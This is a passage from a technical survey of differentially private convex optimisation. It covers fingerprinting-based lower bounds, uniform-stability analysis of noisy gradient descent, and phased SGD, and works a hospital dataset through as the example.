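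4. The probabilities of landing in $K$ separate balls add up to at most 1, so $2^{d/2}\cdot\frac12 e^{-\varepsilon n^*} \le 1$, which means $n^* \ge (d/2 - 1)\ln 2/\varepsilon$.

For the hospital, the last line requires $n^* \ge 346$. With fewer informative records, no such algorithm exists, so on some $S_i$ the output is at least $1/16$ from the minimiser with probability above one half. Its excess risk is then at least $n^*/(512n)$, which is of order $d/(\varepsilon n)$. If the whole dataset has fewer than about $d/\varepsilon$ records, padding is unnecessary and the excess risk is a constant fraction of $LD$, which weights chosen without looking at the data also achieve, up to a constant.

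The factor of 512 comes from the small spacing between the vectors. Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, gave a shorter proof for private averages that needs only two random datasets and gives a better constant for the linear loss. Let $v$ and $v'$ be independent random sign vectors, and build one padded dataset from each. The output on the second dataset is independent of $v$, so by Hoeffding's inequality its inner product with $v$ exceeds one half with probability at most $e^{-d/8}$. By group privacy, the same event has probability at most $e^{\varepsilon n^* - d/8}$ on the first dataset. With $n^* = 124$ this bound is 0.37. The hospital's algorithm therefore has an excess risk of at least $n^*/(2n) = 0.00062$ with probability at least 0.63, so its expected excess risk is at least 0.00039. Rescaling from $D = 2$ to $D = 1$ halves this to 0.0002.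 The best upper bound for the exponential mechanism was 0.02, so the rate is certain but its constant is known only to within a factor of a hundred.

### Fingerprinting: the bound for approximate privacy

Packing fails under approximate privacy because the slack grows too fast with group size. For a group of $k$ records, the slack is $\delta(e^{k\varepsilon} - 1)/(e^\varepsilon - 1)$, which exceeds 1 for the hospital once $k$ reaches 15. From that size on, group privacy gives no guarantee, and the packing argument needed groups of hundreds of records.

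The replacement, a fingerprinting code, comes from cryptography. A software distributor hides a different string of bits in each copy of a program. Buyers who want to sell pirated copies can compare theirs and find the hidden bits where they differ. Where all their copies agree, they cannot tell the hidden bits from the program, so they leave them alone. A fingerprinting code consists of randomly chosen strings and a tracing procedure that identifies at least one of the pirates from any copy made this way, and almost never accuses an innocent buyer.

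*Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2013) applies such codes to algorithms that publish the average of every column of a dataset. Each record holds one buyer's string. In a column where every record has a 1, an accurate average is close to 1, so rounding the published averages gives a pirated copy that the code can trace. Tracing it identifies some record in the dataset with substantial probability. If that record is replaced, privacy requires the procedure to accuse its original owner almost as often as before, but the owner is now innocent, and the code rarely accuses innocent buyers. A code needs about $(n^*)^2$ columns to trace one of $n^*$ pirates, so a private algorithm with $\varepsilon = 1$ can be accurate on $d$ columns only if $n^*$ is at least of order $\sqrt d$.

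Bassily and colleagues took their hard datasets from a fingerprinting code. They also had to check that the mean of the code's records is long, because a private estimate of the mean's direction gives a private estimate of the mean only when its length is known. Later proofs replace the code with a short calculation, the fingerprinting lemma, which can be applied directly to the linear loss.

For each coordinate $j$, draw an average $p_j$ uniformly from $[-1, 1]$. Then draw the signs $s_{ij} = \pm 1$ of the $n^*$ informative records independently with mean $p_j$, and set $x_i = s_i/\sqrt d$. Let $w$ be the algorithm's output, and let $g(p)$ be the expected value of $w_j$ when $p_j = p$. A sign $s$ has probability $(1 + sp)/2$, and the derivative of its logarithm is $(s - p)/(1 - p^2)$. Hence

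$$(1 - p^2)\,g'(p) = \mathbb{E}\Big[w_j\sum_i (s_{ij} - p)\Big].$$

Averaging over $p$ and integrating by parts turns the left side into $\frac12\int_{-1}^{1}(1-p^2)g'(p)\,dp = \int_{-1}^{1} p\,g(p)\,dp$, which is $2\,\mathbb{E}[p_jw_j]$. Adding up the coordinates gives

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\,\langle w, s_i - p\rangle = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\langle w, p\rangle.$$

The score of record $i$ is $\langle w, s_i - p\rangle$, which measures how much more the output $w$ aligns with that record than with the averages $p$. An output that points in the direction of $p$ makes the right side about $1.15\sqrt d$, so an accurate algorithm must have a large total score.

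Privacy keeps each score small. Replace record $i$ by a fresh draw and run the algorithm again. The new output is independent of $s_i$ once $p$ is fixed, so its score with $s_i$ has mean zero. Its variance is $\sum_j w_j^2(1 - p_j^2)$, which is at most 1. Going back to the original dataset can raise the positive part of the score by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$ and lower the negative part by the same factor, apart from events of probability $\delta$ in which the score is at most $2\sqrt d$. The expected score of each record is therefore at most

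$$B = \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - e^{-\varepsilon}}{2} + 4\delta\sqrt d,$$

which is about $\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$ and 1.18 for the hospital.

With $n^*$ records, the total score is at most $n^*B$, so $\mathbb{E}\langle w, p\rangle$ is at most $n^*B/2$. The informative records' own mean differs slightly from $p/\sqrt d$, and allowing for this adds $B$ to that limit. Their mean has a length of about 0.58 or more, so after padding the expected excess risk is at least

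$$\frac{n^*}{n}\left(0.58 - \frac{(n^*/2 + 1)\,B}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Choosing $n^*$ close to $\sqrt d/(2\varepsilon)$ makes this of order $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$. For the hospital, $n^*$ is 16 and the bound is 0.00004, or 0.00002 with $D = 1$. The bound holds on average over random datasets, so it also holds for at least one dataset. The upper bound for noisy gradient descent was 0.0034. The factor $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ missing from the lower bound, which is 3.7 here, explains only part of the difference.

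### Squared losses

Strongly convex losses allow a smaller error, and the matching lower bounds come from the squared distance $f(w, x) = \frac12\|w - x\|^2$. On the unit ball, this loss is strongly convex with $\lambda = 1$ and has gradients of length at most 2. The data mean $\bar x$ minimises the empirical risk, and the excess empirical risk of $w$ equals $\frac12\|w - \bar x\|^2$.

The same datasets can be used again. In the packing argument their means are $(n^*/n)v_i$, which are at least $n^*/(8n)$ apart, so no purely private algorithm can come within $n^*/(16n)$ of the mean on all of them. The excess risk is therefore at least of order $d^2/(\varepsilon^2n^2)$. Under approximate privacy, the fingerprinting argument gives a lower bound of order $d/(\varepsilon^2n^2)$. These bounds are the squares of those for linear losses, and for the hospital they are about 0.0001 and 0.0000001.

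In other units, both bounds gain a factor of $L^2/\lambda$ if $\lambda$ is of order $L/D$. When the curvature is weaker, the lower bound stays at its value for $\lambda = L/D$, while the upper bounds keep growing like $1/\lambda$. For a loss with $\lambda = 0.01L/D$, Bassily and colleagues' proof therefore leaves a 100-fold gap between the bounds. Their upper bound for pure privacy also contains an extra $\ln n$.

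### The factor of log(1/δ)

The 2014 lower bound for approximate privacy did not depend on $\delta$, so it could not be tight for every $\delta$. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the guarantee becomes pure privacy, where the error grows like $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. A tight lower bound must therefore increase as $\delta$ shrinks.

Steinke and Ullman found the correct dependence on $\delta$ by combining group privacy with fingerprinting. Suppose an algorithm with $\varepsilon = 1$ publishes accurate column averages from $n$ records. A new algorithm for $n/k$ records can copy each record $k$ times and run the old one on the result. Copying does not change the averages, so the new algorithm is just as accurate. By group privacy, it satisfies approximate privacy with parameters $k$ and roughly $e^k\delta$.

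Even a privacy parameter as large as $k$ is enough for a contradiction. If the tracing procedure accuses innocent people with probability at most $\delta$, privacy limits the chance that it accuses any given member of the dataset to about $e^{k+1}\delta$. But if the algorithm is accurate, the procedure must accuse some member with probability above $k/(12n)$. Both can hold only if $k$ is at least about $\ln(1/(n\delta))$. Taking $k$ just below this value gives the contradiction, and this $k$ is of order $\ln(1/\delta)$ when $\delta$ is well below $1/n$.

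The tracing procedure needs $(n/k)^2\ln(1/\delta)$ columns to be that reliable. An accurate algorithm must therefore have fewer columns than this, up to a constant, and solving for $n$ gives $n \ge \sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}$. Copying the records multiplies the required $n$ by $\ln(1/\delta)$, and the longer code divides it by the square root of the same number. For general $\varepsilon$ and average error $\alpha$ the requirement becomes

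$$n \ge \Omega\left(\frac{\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}}{\alpha\varepsilon}\right).$$

The theorem covers $\delta$ from $2^{-\Omega(n)}$ to a little below $1/n$. The bound cannot grow indefinitely as $\delta$ shrinks, because pure privacy needs only order $d/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ records. The two requirements are equal when $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about $d$, or $\delta$ is about $e^{-1000}$ for the hospital.

Under zCDP the proof is much easier. Bun and Steinke filled a dataset with copies of one random sign vector. The output of an algorithm with parameter $\rho$ carries at most about $\rho n^2$ units of information about such a dataset, while accurate averages reveal an amount of order $d$, so $n$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{d/\rho}$. With padding, this gives an excess risk of order $\sqrt{d/\rho}/n$ for the linear loss. For the hospital, this is 0.0024 with constants dropped, close to the 0.0034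 that noisy gradient descent achieves. The logarithm already appears in the conversion from zCDP to approximate privacy. Steinke and Ullman's theorem is stronger because it also applies to algorithms that satisfy approximate privacy but not zCDP.

For ERM with general convex losses, the rate $\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}/(\varepsilon n)$ is now known to be optimal up to a constant. *Lower Bounds for Differentially Private ERM* (Liu and Lu, 2021) traces the last steps to this result, which were the lower bound from Steinke and Ullman and upper bounds from 2017 and 2019 without the extra logarithms of the 2014 ones. Squaring the bound for averages adds the same logarithm to the squared-loss bound, which becomes $d\ln(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2n^2)$. Objective perturbation matches this bound for smooth losses with enough curvature.

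### Removing the constraint

The linear loss works only on a bounded set, since without one it has no minimum. Liu and Lu showed that this limitation is harmless. Any convex Lipschitz loss on $W$ extends to the whole space by

$$\tilde f(w, z) = \min_{y \in W}\big[f(y, z) + L\|w - y\|\big],$$

which is still convex, has the same Lipschitz constant, and agrees with $f$ inside $W$. Moving a point outside $W$ to the nearest point of $W$ never increases $\tilde f$, and it costs no privacy. An algorithm that did well on the unconstrained problem would therefore do well on the constrained one too, and every lower bound for the second carries over to the first.

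Liu and Lu also proved the bound with the logarithm for a loss that needs no extension, the sum of absolute differences $\|w - z\|_1$ between the weights and a record of zeros and ones. The proof relies on their finding that, in the code of Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, a constant fraction of the columns have averages clearly away from one half. Wrong answers in those columns raise the loss, whereas in a column with equally many zeros and ones, every value between 0 and 1 gives the same average loss. The same construction gives bounds in other norms, which a later section covers. Unconstrained generalised linear models can still avoid the dependence on $d$, because the extended loss is not a generalised linear loss.

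### From the sample to the population

A lower bound for ERM does not automatically apply to SCO, but Bassily and colleagues connected the two in 2019 by resampling. Given a dataset $S$ of $n$ records, they draw $n$ records uniformly with replacement and run a private SCO algorithm on the draws. The expected loss under the uniform distribution on $S$ is exactly the average loss on $S$, so the procedure solves ERM on $S$ with the same excess risk as the SCO algorithm.

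Resampling weakens the privacy guarantee, because one record of $S$ may be drawn several times. On average it is drawn once, and with probability at least $1 - \delta/2$ it is drawn at most $4\ln(2/\delta)$ times. By group privacy, the procedure satisfies the guarantee with parameter $\varepsilon$ if the SCO algorithm has parameter $\varepsilon/(4\ln(2/\delta))$. The lower bound for SCO is smaller than the one for ERM by the same factor, which is 58 for the hospital. This factor is larger than necessary, since a record is drawn more than 9 times with probability only about one in ten million. The argument also gives no bound for SCO at $\varepsilon = 1$, because it would need the ERM bound at $\varepsilon = 58$, and the proof of that bound assumes that $\varepsilon$ is at most 1.

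Both hard instances avoid these losses if the records are random from the start. Let each record be informative with probability $n^*/n$, and otherwise padding, equal to $c$ or $-c$ with equal probability. In the packing argument, samples from two such distributions can share their padding, so they differ in $n^*$ records on average, and in at most $4n^*$ with probability at least three quarters. The counting argument then works with $4n^*$ in place of $n^*$, and the bound for SCO under pure privacy is again of order $d/(\varepsilon n)$. This bound cannot be obtained by resampling, because pure privacy must account for even the tiny chance that one record fills the whole sample.

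The fingerprinting lemma suits SCO even better, because $\langle w, p\rangle$ already measures performance on the population. If the sample contains $n^*$ informative records on average, the total score is at most $n^*B$ as before, and the excess population risk is at least of order $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$. *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization* (2024) gives a version of the lemma for sampled data with true averages much smaller than 1. These small averages serve the same purpose as padding. None of these arguments gives the factor $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ for SCO.

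The sampling term appears even with a single weight $w$ in $[-1, 1]$ and loss $-wx$, where $x$ is $\pm1$ with mean either $1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$. No algorithm can reliably tell the two cases apart from $n$ records, and choosing the wrong end of the interval gives an excess loss of $2/\sqrt n$. The worst case for a private SCO algorithm includes both this distribution and those used to prove the privacy bound, so its error is at least of order $1/\sqrt n$ plus the privacy term.

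### Later forms of fingerprinting

Most work on fingerprinting since 2015 extends it to other problems without changing the ERM bound. *New Lower Bounds for Private Estimation and a Generalized Fingerprinting Lemma* (2022) measures the correlation between the output and summary statistics of the records, instead of the records themselves, which gives new bounds for estimating covariances. *Smooth Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Algorithms via Padding-and-Permuting Fingerprinting Codes* (2023) addresses algorithms that are only weakly accurate. The fingerprinting lemma requires reasonable accuracy in every column, while a proof based on codes requires it only in columns where all records agree. The paper gives a way to build hard datasets for code-based proofs in more problems.

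Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, extended the lemma to records from any finite set of vectors. They choose a random vector $\theta$ in a ball and give each possible record $v$ a probability proportional to $e^{\langle\theta, v\rangle}$. The derivative of the expected output with respect to $\theta$ is again a score. They use the divergence theorem, rather than integrating one coordinate at a time as above, to turn the average total score inside the ball into the average outward component of the output when $\theta$ is on the surface. An accurate output points outwards there because the probabilities favour records aligned with $\theta$.

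Applying the method to all vectors with entries $\pm1$ shows that the total score must be of order $d$, while each record contributes at most order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. This gives $n \ge \Omega(\sqrt d/\varepsilon)$ for constant accuracy. That bound was already known and lacks the logarithm, so the ERM rate does not change. The method does give new bounds for answering very many statistical questions about one dataset, including a factor $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ that earlier proofs had missed.

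Lyu and Talwar also found that the number of records needed depends on which records are possible. Suppose that the records come from a known random set of $N$ sign vectors, with $N$ far larger than $d$ but far smaller than $2^d$. For errors per coordinate well above $\sqrt{\ln N/d}$, an algorithm with approximate privacy needs a number of records that does not depend on $d$. For errors well below that threshold, it again needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ divided by the error. The $\sqrt d$ bound at constant accuracy thus relies on datasets whose records can be any sign vector.

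*Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory* (2026) uses the fingerprinting lemma to bound how much memory a private algorithm needs when some people contribute many records. This result has no bearing on the error of ERM.

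## From the data at hand to the whole population: stability

By 2014, noisy gradient descent came within logarithmic factors of the best possible ERM error, but the upper bounds on population error for general convex losses were well above the lower bound for SCO. Bassily and colleagues closed this gap in 2019 by bounding how much a single record can change the output of noisy gradient descent.

### Why a good fit is not enough

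In the example with random bits, a perfect fit fails only when the number of weights is exponential in the number of records. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that six weights per record are enough. Take $2^{d/6}$ vectors of length 1, no two of which have an inner product above one half. Each record $z$ is a random subset that includes each vector with probability one half. The loss on the unit ball is

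$$f(w, z) = \max\Big\{\tfrac12,\ \max_{v \in z}\,\langle v, w\rangle\Big\}.$$

The minimum loss on every record is one half, attained at $w = 0$. If $w$ is one of the vectors, its loss is 1 on records that include it and one half on the others, so its expected loss is three quarters. With at most $d/6$ records, there is a more than even chance that some vector appears in none of them. That vector minimises the average loss over the records, but its expected loss is a quarter above the minimum. Feldman built a smooth version of this example in which the same thing happens.

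With more records, every vector appears in at least one of them, but there are so many vectors that a few appear in far fewer than half. At the vector that appears least often, the average loss is below the expected loss by order $\sqrt{d/n}$. A proof based on uniform convergence therefore cannot guarantee a smaller error, however accurate the private algorithm is on the sample.

Points that nearly minimise the average loss do better than this. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) proved in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that the excess population risk of such points is at most of order $d/n + 1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. The proof uses the gap between each loss and its tangent at the population minimiser. This gap is never negative, and the task is to distinguish an average gap of, say, 0.01 from one of 0.02. This is like telling apart two coins that land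 heads with those probabilities, which takes on the order of 100 tosses, whereas telling 0.49 from 0.51 takes on the order of 10,000.

The theorem covers every near-minimiser, including private ones. Under pure privacy with $\varepsilon \le 1$, the privacy term $d/(\varepsilon n)$ is at least $d/n$, so any algorithm with the optimal ERM error is also optimal for SCO up to logarithmic factors. Under approximate privacy, $d/n$ exceeds the optimal rate once $d$ is well above $\sqrt n$. For the hospital, $d/n$ is 0.01. Feldman's construction shows that the $d/n$ term is unavoidable for some minimisers, so a better bound must use a property of the algorithm other than its accuracy on the sample.

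Fitting the data too closely can even guarantee failure on the population. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) constructs a problem with $6n$ weights where, with probability at least one half, every point whose average loss is within order $n^{-3/2}$ of the minimum has constant excess population risk. With 100,000 records, that margin is about 0.00000003. The error bound for a private algorithm with 600,000 weights is about 0.03, so privacy noise would normally prevent such a close fit.

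### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced the alternative to uniform convergence in 2002. An algorithm $A$ is $\alpha$-uniformly stable if, for all neighbouring datasets $S$ and $S'$ and every record $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(A(S), z) - f(A(S'), z)\big] \le \alpha,$$

where the average is over the algorithm's own randomness. This bounds the gap between sample and population by a swapping argument. Draw $S$ and one extra record $z'$ from $P$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z'$. Since $z_i$ plays no part in $A(S^{(i)})$, it serves there as a fresh test record, and the expected loss on it equals the expected population loss of $A(S)$. Hence

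$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(A(S)) - \hat F(A(S))\big] = \frac1n\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[f(A(S^{(i)}), z_i) - f(A(S), z_i)\big] \le \alpha.$$

In expectation, the smallest average loss is no larger than the smallest population loss, so the excess population risk is at most the excess empirical risk plus $\alpha$.

Differential privacy is itself a form of stability. The loss on any record varies by at most $LD$ over $W$, so replacing one training record changes its expected value by at most $LD(e^\varepsilon - 1 + \delta)$. For small $\varepsilon$ this is about $LD\varepsilon$, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ it is $1.7LD$, which is worse than trivial. In 2014 Bassily and colleagues got a useful bound from it by running their algorithm with a much smaller $\varepsilon$ than anyone had asked for. Ignoring logarithms, the stability error $LD\varepsilon$ equals the ERM error $LD\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$ at $\varepsilon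 = d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, and the total error is then of order

$$LD\,\frac{d^{1/4}}{\sqrt n}.$$

For the hospital this is about 0.018, more than five times the sampling term. Adding a quadratic penalty to make the loss strongly convex gave them $LDd^{1/4}/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$, which is no better. For generalised linear models, such as the hospital's logistic regression, they already had error of order $1/\sqrt n$ whenever $n$ was well above $d/\varepsilon^2$. They left open the correct dependence on $d$ for other convex losses.

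### How far two runs drift apart

The bound $LD\varepsilon$ holds for every private algorithm, and noisy gradient descent is far more stable than that. The version from 2019 takes $T$ steps of fixed size $\eta$, uses the average gradient of a random batch of $m$ records at each step, and returns the average of its points. The variance of the noise in each coordinate is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{8TL^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2n^2}.$$

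Now run the algorithm on two neighbouring datasets with the same batches and the same noise. The noise shifts both runs equally, so it does not affect the distance between them. What matters is whether a gradient step on a shared record can push two points $w$ and $w'$ apart. Let $g$ and $g'$ be the gradients of the record's loss at the two points. For a convex $\beta$-smooth loss, $\langle g - g', w - w'\rangle$ is at least $\|g - g'\|^2/\beta$, and expanding the square gives

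$$\|(w - \eta g) - (w' - \eta g')\|^2 \le \|w - w'\|^2 - \eta\Big(\frac2\beta - \eta\Big)\|g - g'\|^2.$$

If $\eta \le 2/\beta$, the step never increases the distance. Moving back to $W$ doesn't either, so only the replaced record can separate the runs. Each time it appears in a batch it adds at most $2L\eta/m$ to the distance, and it appears $m/n$ times per batch on average. The expected distance therefore grows by at most $2L\eta/n$ per step, whatever the batch size. After $t$ steps it is at most $2L\eta t/n$, and for the average of the points it is about half the final value, $L\eta T/n$. Multiplying by the Lipschitz constant gives the uniform stability:

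$$\alpha = \frac{L^2T\eta}{n}.$$

### Balancing the errors

The empirical error of noisy gradient descent is at most $D^2/(2\eta T) + \eta(L^2 + d\sigma^2)/2$, as for full gradients. Substituting the noise variance and adding $\alpha$ bounds the excess population risk by

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta L^2}{2} + \eta T L^2\left(\frac1n + \frac{4d\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2n^2}\right).$$

The product $\eta T$ limits how far the gradient steps can carry the weights. If it is too small, the algorithm stops short of the minimiser. If it is too large, one record has too much influence and too much noise accumulates. When the dimension is moderate, the best value is of order $D\sqrt n/L$. The middle term depends on $\eta$ alone, so it becomes small if the algorithm takes many short steps. The best step size for a given $T$ turns the bound into

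$$LD\sqrt{\frac1T + \frac2n + \frac{8d\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2n^2}},$$

and with $T$ of order $n$ this is the optimal SCO rate up to a constant.

Bassily and colleagues use the smaller of $n/8$ and $\varepsilon^2n^2/(32d\ln(1/\delta))$ steps. For the hospital this means 12,500 steps, and the bound above is 0.011. The step size is about 0.0076, so the condition $\eta \le 2/\beta$ allows any $\beta$ up to about 260, a thousand times its value for the logistic loss.

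The batch size $m$ does not appear in the error, but it matters for privacy and computation. Amplification by sampling is weak when a step has little noise, so $m$ must be at least about $n\sqrt{\varepsilon/(4T)}$, or 447 records. One record can then move the batch average by at most 0.0045, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.012 in each coordinate. The run uses about 5.6 million gradients, or 56 per patient, and this number grows like $n^{3/2}$.

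Increasing $\eta T$ can increase the generalisation error itself, not just the upper bound on it. Burla and Livni constructed non-smooth problems where ordinary gradient descent on the unit ball has a generalisation error of at least order $\sqrt{\eta T/n^{3/2}}$. This lower bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$ when $\eta T$ is $\sqrt n$ and constant when $\eta T$ is $n^{3/2}$.

Objective perturbation is optimal for SCO by the same reasoning. With the same random linear term, the minimisers for two neighbouring datasets are at most $2L/(\lambda n)$ apart, so the method is uniformly stable with $\alpha = 2L^2/(\lambda n)$. A penalty $\lambda$ of order $L/D$ times the optimal rate balances $\alpha$ against the other errors. For the smooth losses that the method's privacy proof covers, Bassily and colleagues also gave a version with an approximate solver that needs only about $n\ln n$ gradient evaluations.

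### When privacy starts to cost

Privacy therefore changes the rate of SCO only once $d\ln(1/\delta)$ exceeds $\varepsilon^2n$, which for the hospital means above about 7,200 measurements per patient. This threshold is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it would be about 72. The threshold also grows almost in proportion to the number of records. With a million patients, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$, it is about 62,000.

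The privacy term also matters less as data accumulate, because it falls like $1/n$ while the sampling term falls like $1/\sqrt n$. With 1,000 measurements, the privacy term is over a third of the sampling term at 100,000 patients, and about an eighth at a million patients and $\delta = 10^{-7}$.

The improvement over 2014 is largest when there are about as many weights as records. At $d = n = 100{,}000$, the old bound $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ is 0.056 without its logarithmic factors. The new privacy term, including its logarithm, is 0.012, which is 3.7 times the sampling term. The lower bound for SCO shows that little further improvement is possible.

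### Losses with kinks

The stability proof fails for the hinge loss and the median, because a gradient step on a loss with a kink can push two points apart. With the loss $|w|$ and a step size of 0.1, the points $0.01$ and $-0.01$ move to $-0.09$ and $0.09$, so their distance grows from 0.02 to 0.18 in one step, even though both runs used the same record.

In 2019 Bassily and colleagues dealt with this by replacing each record's loss with its Moreau envelope,

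$$f_\beta(w, z) = \min_{v \in W}\Big(f(v, z) + \frac\beta2\|w - v\|^2\Big).$$

The envelope of $|w|$ is the parabola $\beta w^2/2$ for $|w| \le 1/\beta$, and the straight line $|w| - 1/(2\beta)$ beyond it. For any convex, $L$-Lipschitz loss, the envelope is convex, $\beta$-smooth and $2L$-Lipschitz. It is never above the original loss and at most $L^2/(2\beta)$ below it.

A larger $\beta$ keeps the smoothed loss closer to the original but requires shorter steps. Since the algorithm works with $\beta$ as large as order $L\sqrt n/D$, the smoothing error can be as small as order $LD/\sqrt n$, no larger than the sampling term. For the hospital, with $W$ a ball of radius one half, $\beta$ would be about 158, which makes the smoothing error at most 0.0032. Smoothing therefore gives the optimal SCO rate for every convex Lipschitz loss, with a constant 2.4 times the one in the theorem for smooth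 losses. An error of order $1/\sqrt n$ would be too large for ERM, where Huberisation failed because of the same trade-off.

The envelope is hard to compute. Its gradient at $w$ is $\beta(w - v^*)$, where $v^*$ is the point that attains the minimum, so every gradient requires solving a small optimisation problem. The stability proof still holds with an error of about $L/n$ in each gradient, and plain gradient descent takes up to about $n^3/2$ steps to reach that accuracy. The outer algorithm uses $n^{3/2}$ gradients, so the total is of order $n^{4.5}$. For the hospital it is about $3 \times 10^{21}$ gradients, or roughly 90,000 years at a billion per second. Particular losses can need much less computation. For the hinge loss, a formula gives $v^*$ directly if $v$ may range over all vectors.

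Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, showed that smoothing is unnecessary. By convexity, $\langle g - g', w - w'\rangle$ is never negative, even at a kink. A step on a shared record therefore increases the squared distance between two runs by at most $4\eta^2L^2$, and $T$ such steps separate them by at most $2\eta L\sqrt T$. The stability bound becomes

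$$\alpha = O\left(L^2\Big(\eta\sqrt T + \frac{\eta T}{n}\Big)\right),$$

and in high dimensions it is tight up to a constant. With $n^2$ steps of size about $D/(Ln^{3/2})$, both terms are of order $LD/\sqrt n$, and $\eta T$ is still of order $D\sqrt n/L$. The resulting private algorithm is essentially the one from 2014, with a constant step size and the same 10 billion gradients for the hospital.

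The short steps are necessary when an algorithm reuses its records. Without privacy, one pass of stochastic gradient descent with a step size of order $1/\sqrt n$ has the optimal population error, even for losses with kinks. Each step uses a fresh record, whose gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, so the proof does not need stability. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) proves that a second pass with the same step size can raise the excess population risk to a constant when the number of weights is proportional to $n$. For smooth losses, a second pass at most doubles the stability bound.

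A single pass is harder to make private, because each record's gradient needs a lot of noise if the algorithm uses it only once. In 2020, Feldman and colleagues nevertheless found private algorithms that reach the optimal rate with about $n$ gradients for smooth losses and about $n^2$ for non-smooth losses.

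## Shrinking the search region in phases: optimal rates in one pass

Output perturbation adds noise to a finished solution, which can raise the loss by up to $L$ per unit of noise length. If more records are available, another round of optimisation can start from the noisy solution, which corrects most of this increase. Repeating this is called localisation, because each round narrows the region known to contain a near-optimal solution. Feldman and colleagues used it in 2020 to reach the optimal SCO rate under approximate privacy with a single pass over the data.

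### Phased SGD

Their algorithm, phased SGD, does the following in phase $i$:

1. It takes $n_i = n/2^i$ records that no other phase uses.
2. Starting from the previous output $w_{i-1}$, it makes one pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent over them, with step size $\eta_i = \eta/4^i$. It averages the points along the way to get $\bar w_i$.
3. It releases $w_i = \bar w_i + \xi_i$, where $\xi_i$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $2L\eta_i/s$ in each coordinate.

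The algorithm returns the output of the last phase, phase $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$. For the hospital, there are 17 phases. The first uses 50,000 patients, the second 25,000, and the last few only one or two each.

Each record affects one step of one phase. Replacing it moves the resulting iterate by at most $2L\eta_i$, and if $\eta_i \le 2/\beta$ the later steps cannot increase the distance between the original and changed iterates. The average $\bar w_i$ therefore has sensitivity at most $2L\eta_i$, so releasing $w_i$ satisfies zCDP with $\rho = s^2/2$. Because the phases use separate records, the whole algorithm satisfies the same guarantee. In the running example $\rho = 0.0175$, which gives $s = 0.187$.

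### The telescoping proof

Each gradient comes from a fresh record, so on average it equals the gradient of the population loss. The standard analysis of stochastic gradient descent then bounds the population error directly, without any stability argument. For every point $u$ chosen before the phase begins,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(\bar w_i) - F(u)\big] \le \frac{1}{2\eta_i n_i}\,\mathbb{E}\|u - w_{i-1}\|^2 + \frac{L^2\eta_i}{2}.$$

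In the first phase, take $u$ to be the population minimiser $w^*$, which is at most $D$ away from the start. In each later phase, take $u = \bar w_{i-1}$, the previous average before noise. Its distance from the starting point is the length of the noise $\xi_{i-1}$. Adding up the inequalities cancels every intermediate loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[F(w_k)] - F(w^*) \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta_1 n_1} + \sum_{i=2}^{k} \frac{\mathbb{E}\|\xi_{i-1}\|^2}{2\eta_i n_i} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\eta_i L^2}{2} + L\,\mathbb{E}\|\xi_k\|.$$

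From one phase to the next, the squared noise length falls by a factor of 16, while $\eta_i n_i$ falls by a factor of 8. Each term of the first sum is therefore half the one before. Only the last noise vector costs $L$ per unit of length, and it is negligible, because the noise has shrunk by a factor of 4 in every phase. The total is

$$\frac{4D^2}{\eta n} + \frac{16\,dL^2\eta}{s^2 n} + \frac{\eta L^2}{6},$$

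and the best step size makes it

$$LD\sqrt{\frac{8}{3n} + \frac{256\,d}{s^2n^2}}.$$

This is the optimal SCO rate up to a constant. For the hospital, the noise vector has length about 0.25 after the first phase and 0.06 after the second.

Feldman and colleagues state their bound as

$$10LD\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\sqrt d}{sn}\right),$$

writing $\rho$ for the quantity called $s$ here. Their algorithm adds noise of standard deviation $4L\eta_i/s$, twice what the sensitivity requires, and their proof then leaves out the factor of 4. Correcting this changes the constant but not the rate. With the smaller noise, the calculation above gives a privacy term with a constant of 16 instead of 10 and a sampling term with a constant below 2.

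### What the constants do

The paper converts to approximate privacy with the formula $\varepsilon = 2s\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$. For the hospital this gives $s = 0.13$ and a stated bound of 0.055, nearly thirteen times the optimal rate of 0.0043 (constants dropped). The corrected calculation, with $s = 0.187$, gives a bound of 0.028.

The constants also change how much error privacy appears to add. In the constant-free rate, privacy adds a little over a third to the hospital's sampling error. The corrected bound is 0.028 with the privacy term and 0.005 without it, so privacy multiplies the guaranteed error by more than five. For 1,000 measurements, the privacy and sampling terms are equal at about 14,000 patients in the constant-free rate and at 2.7 million in the corrected bound. These are upper bounds, so the true error may be much lower.

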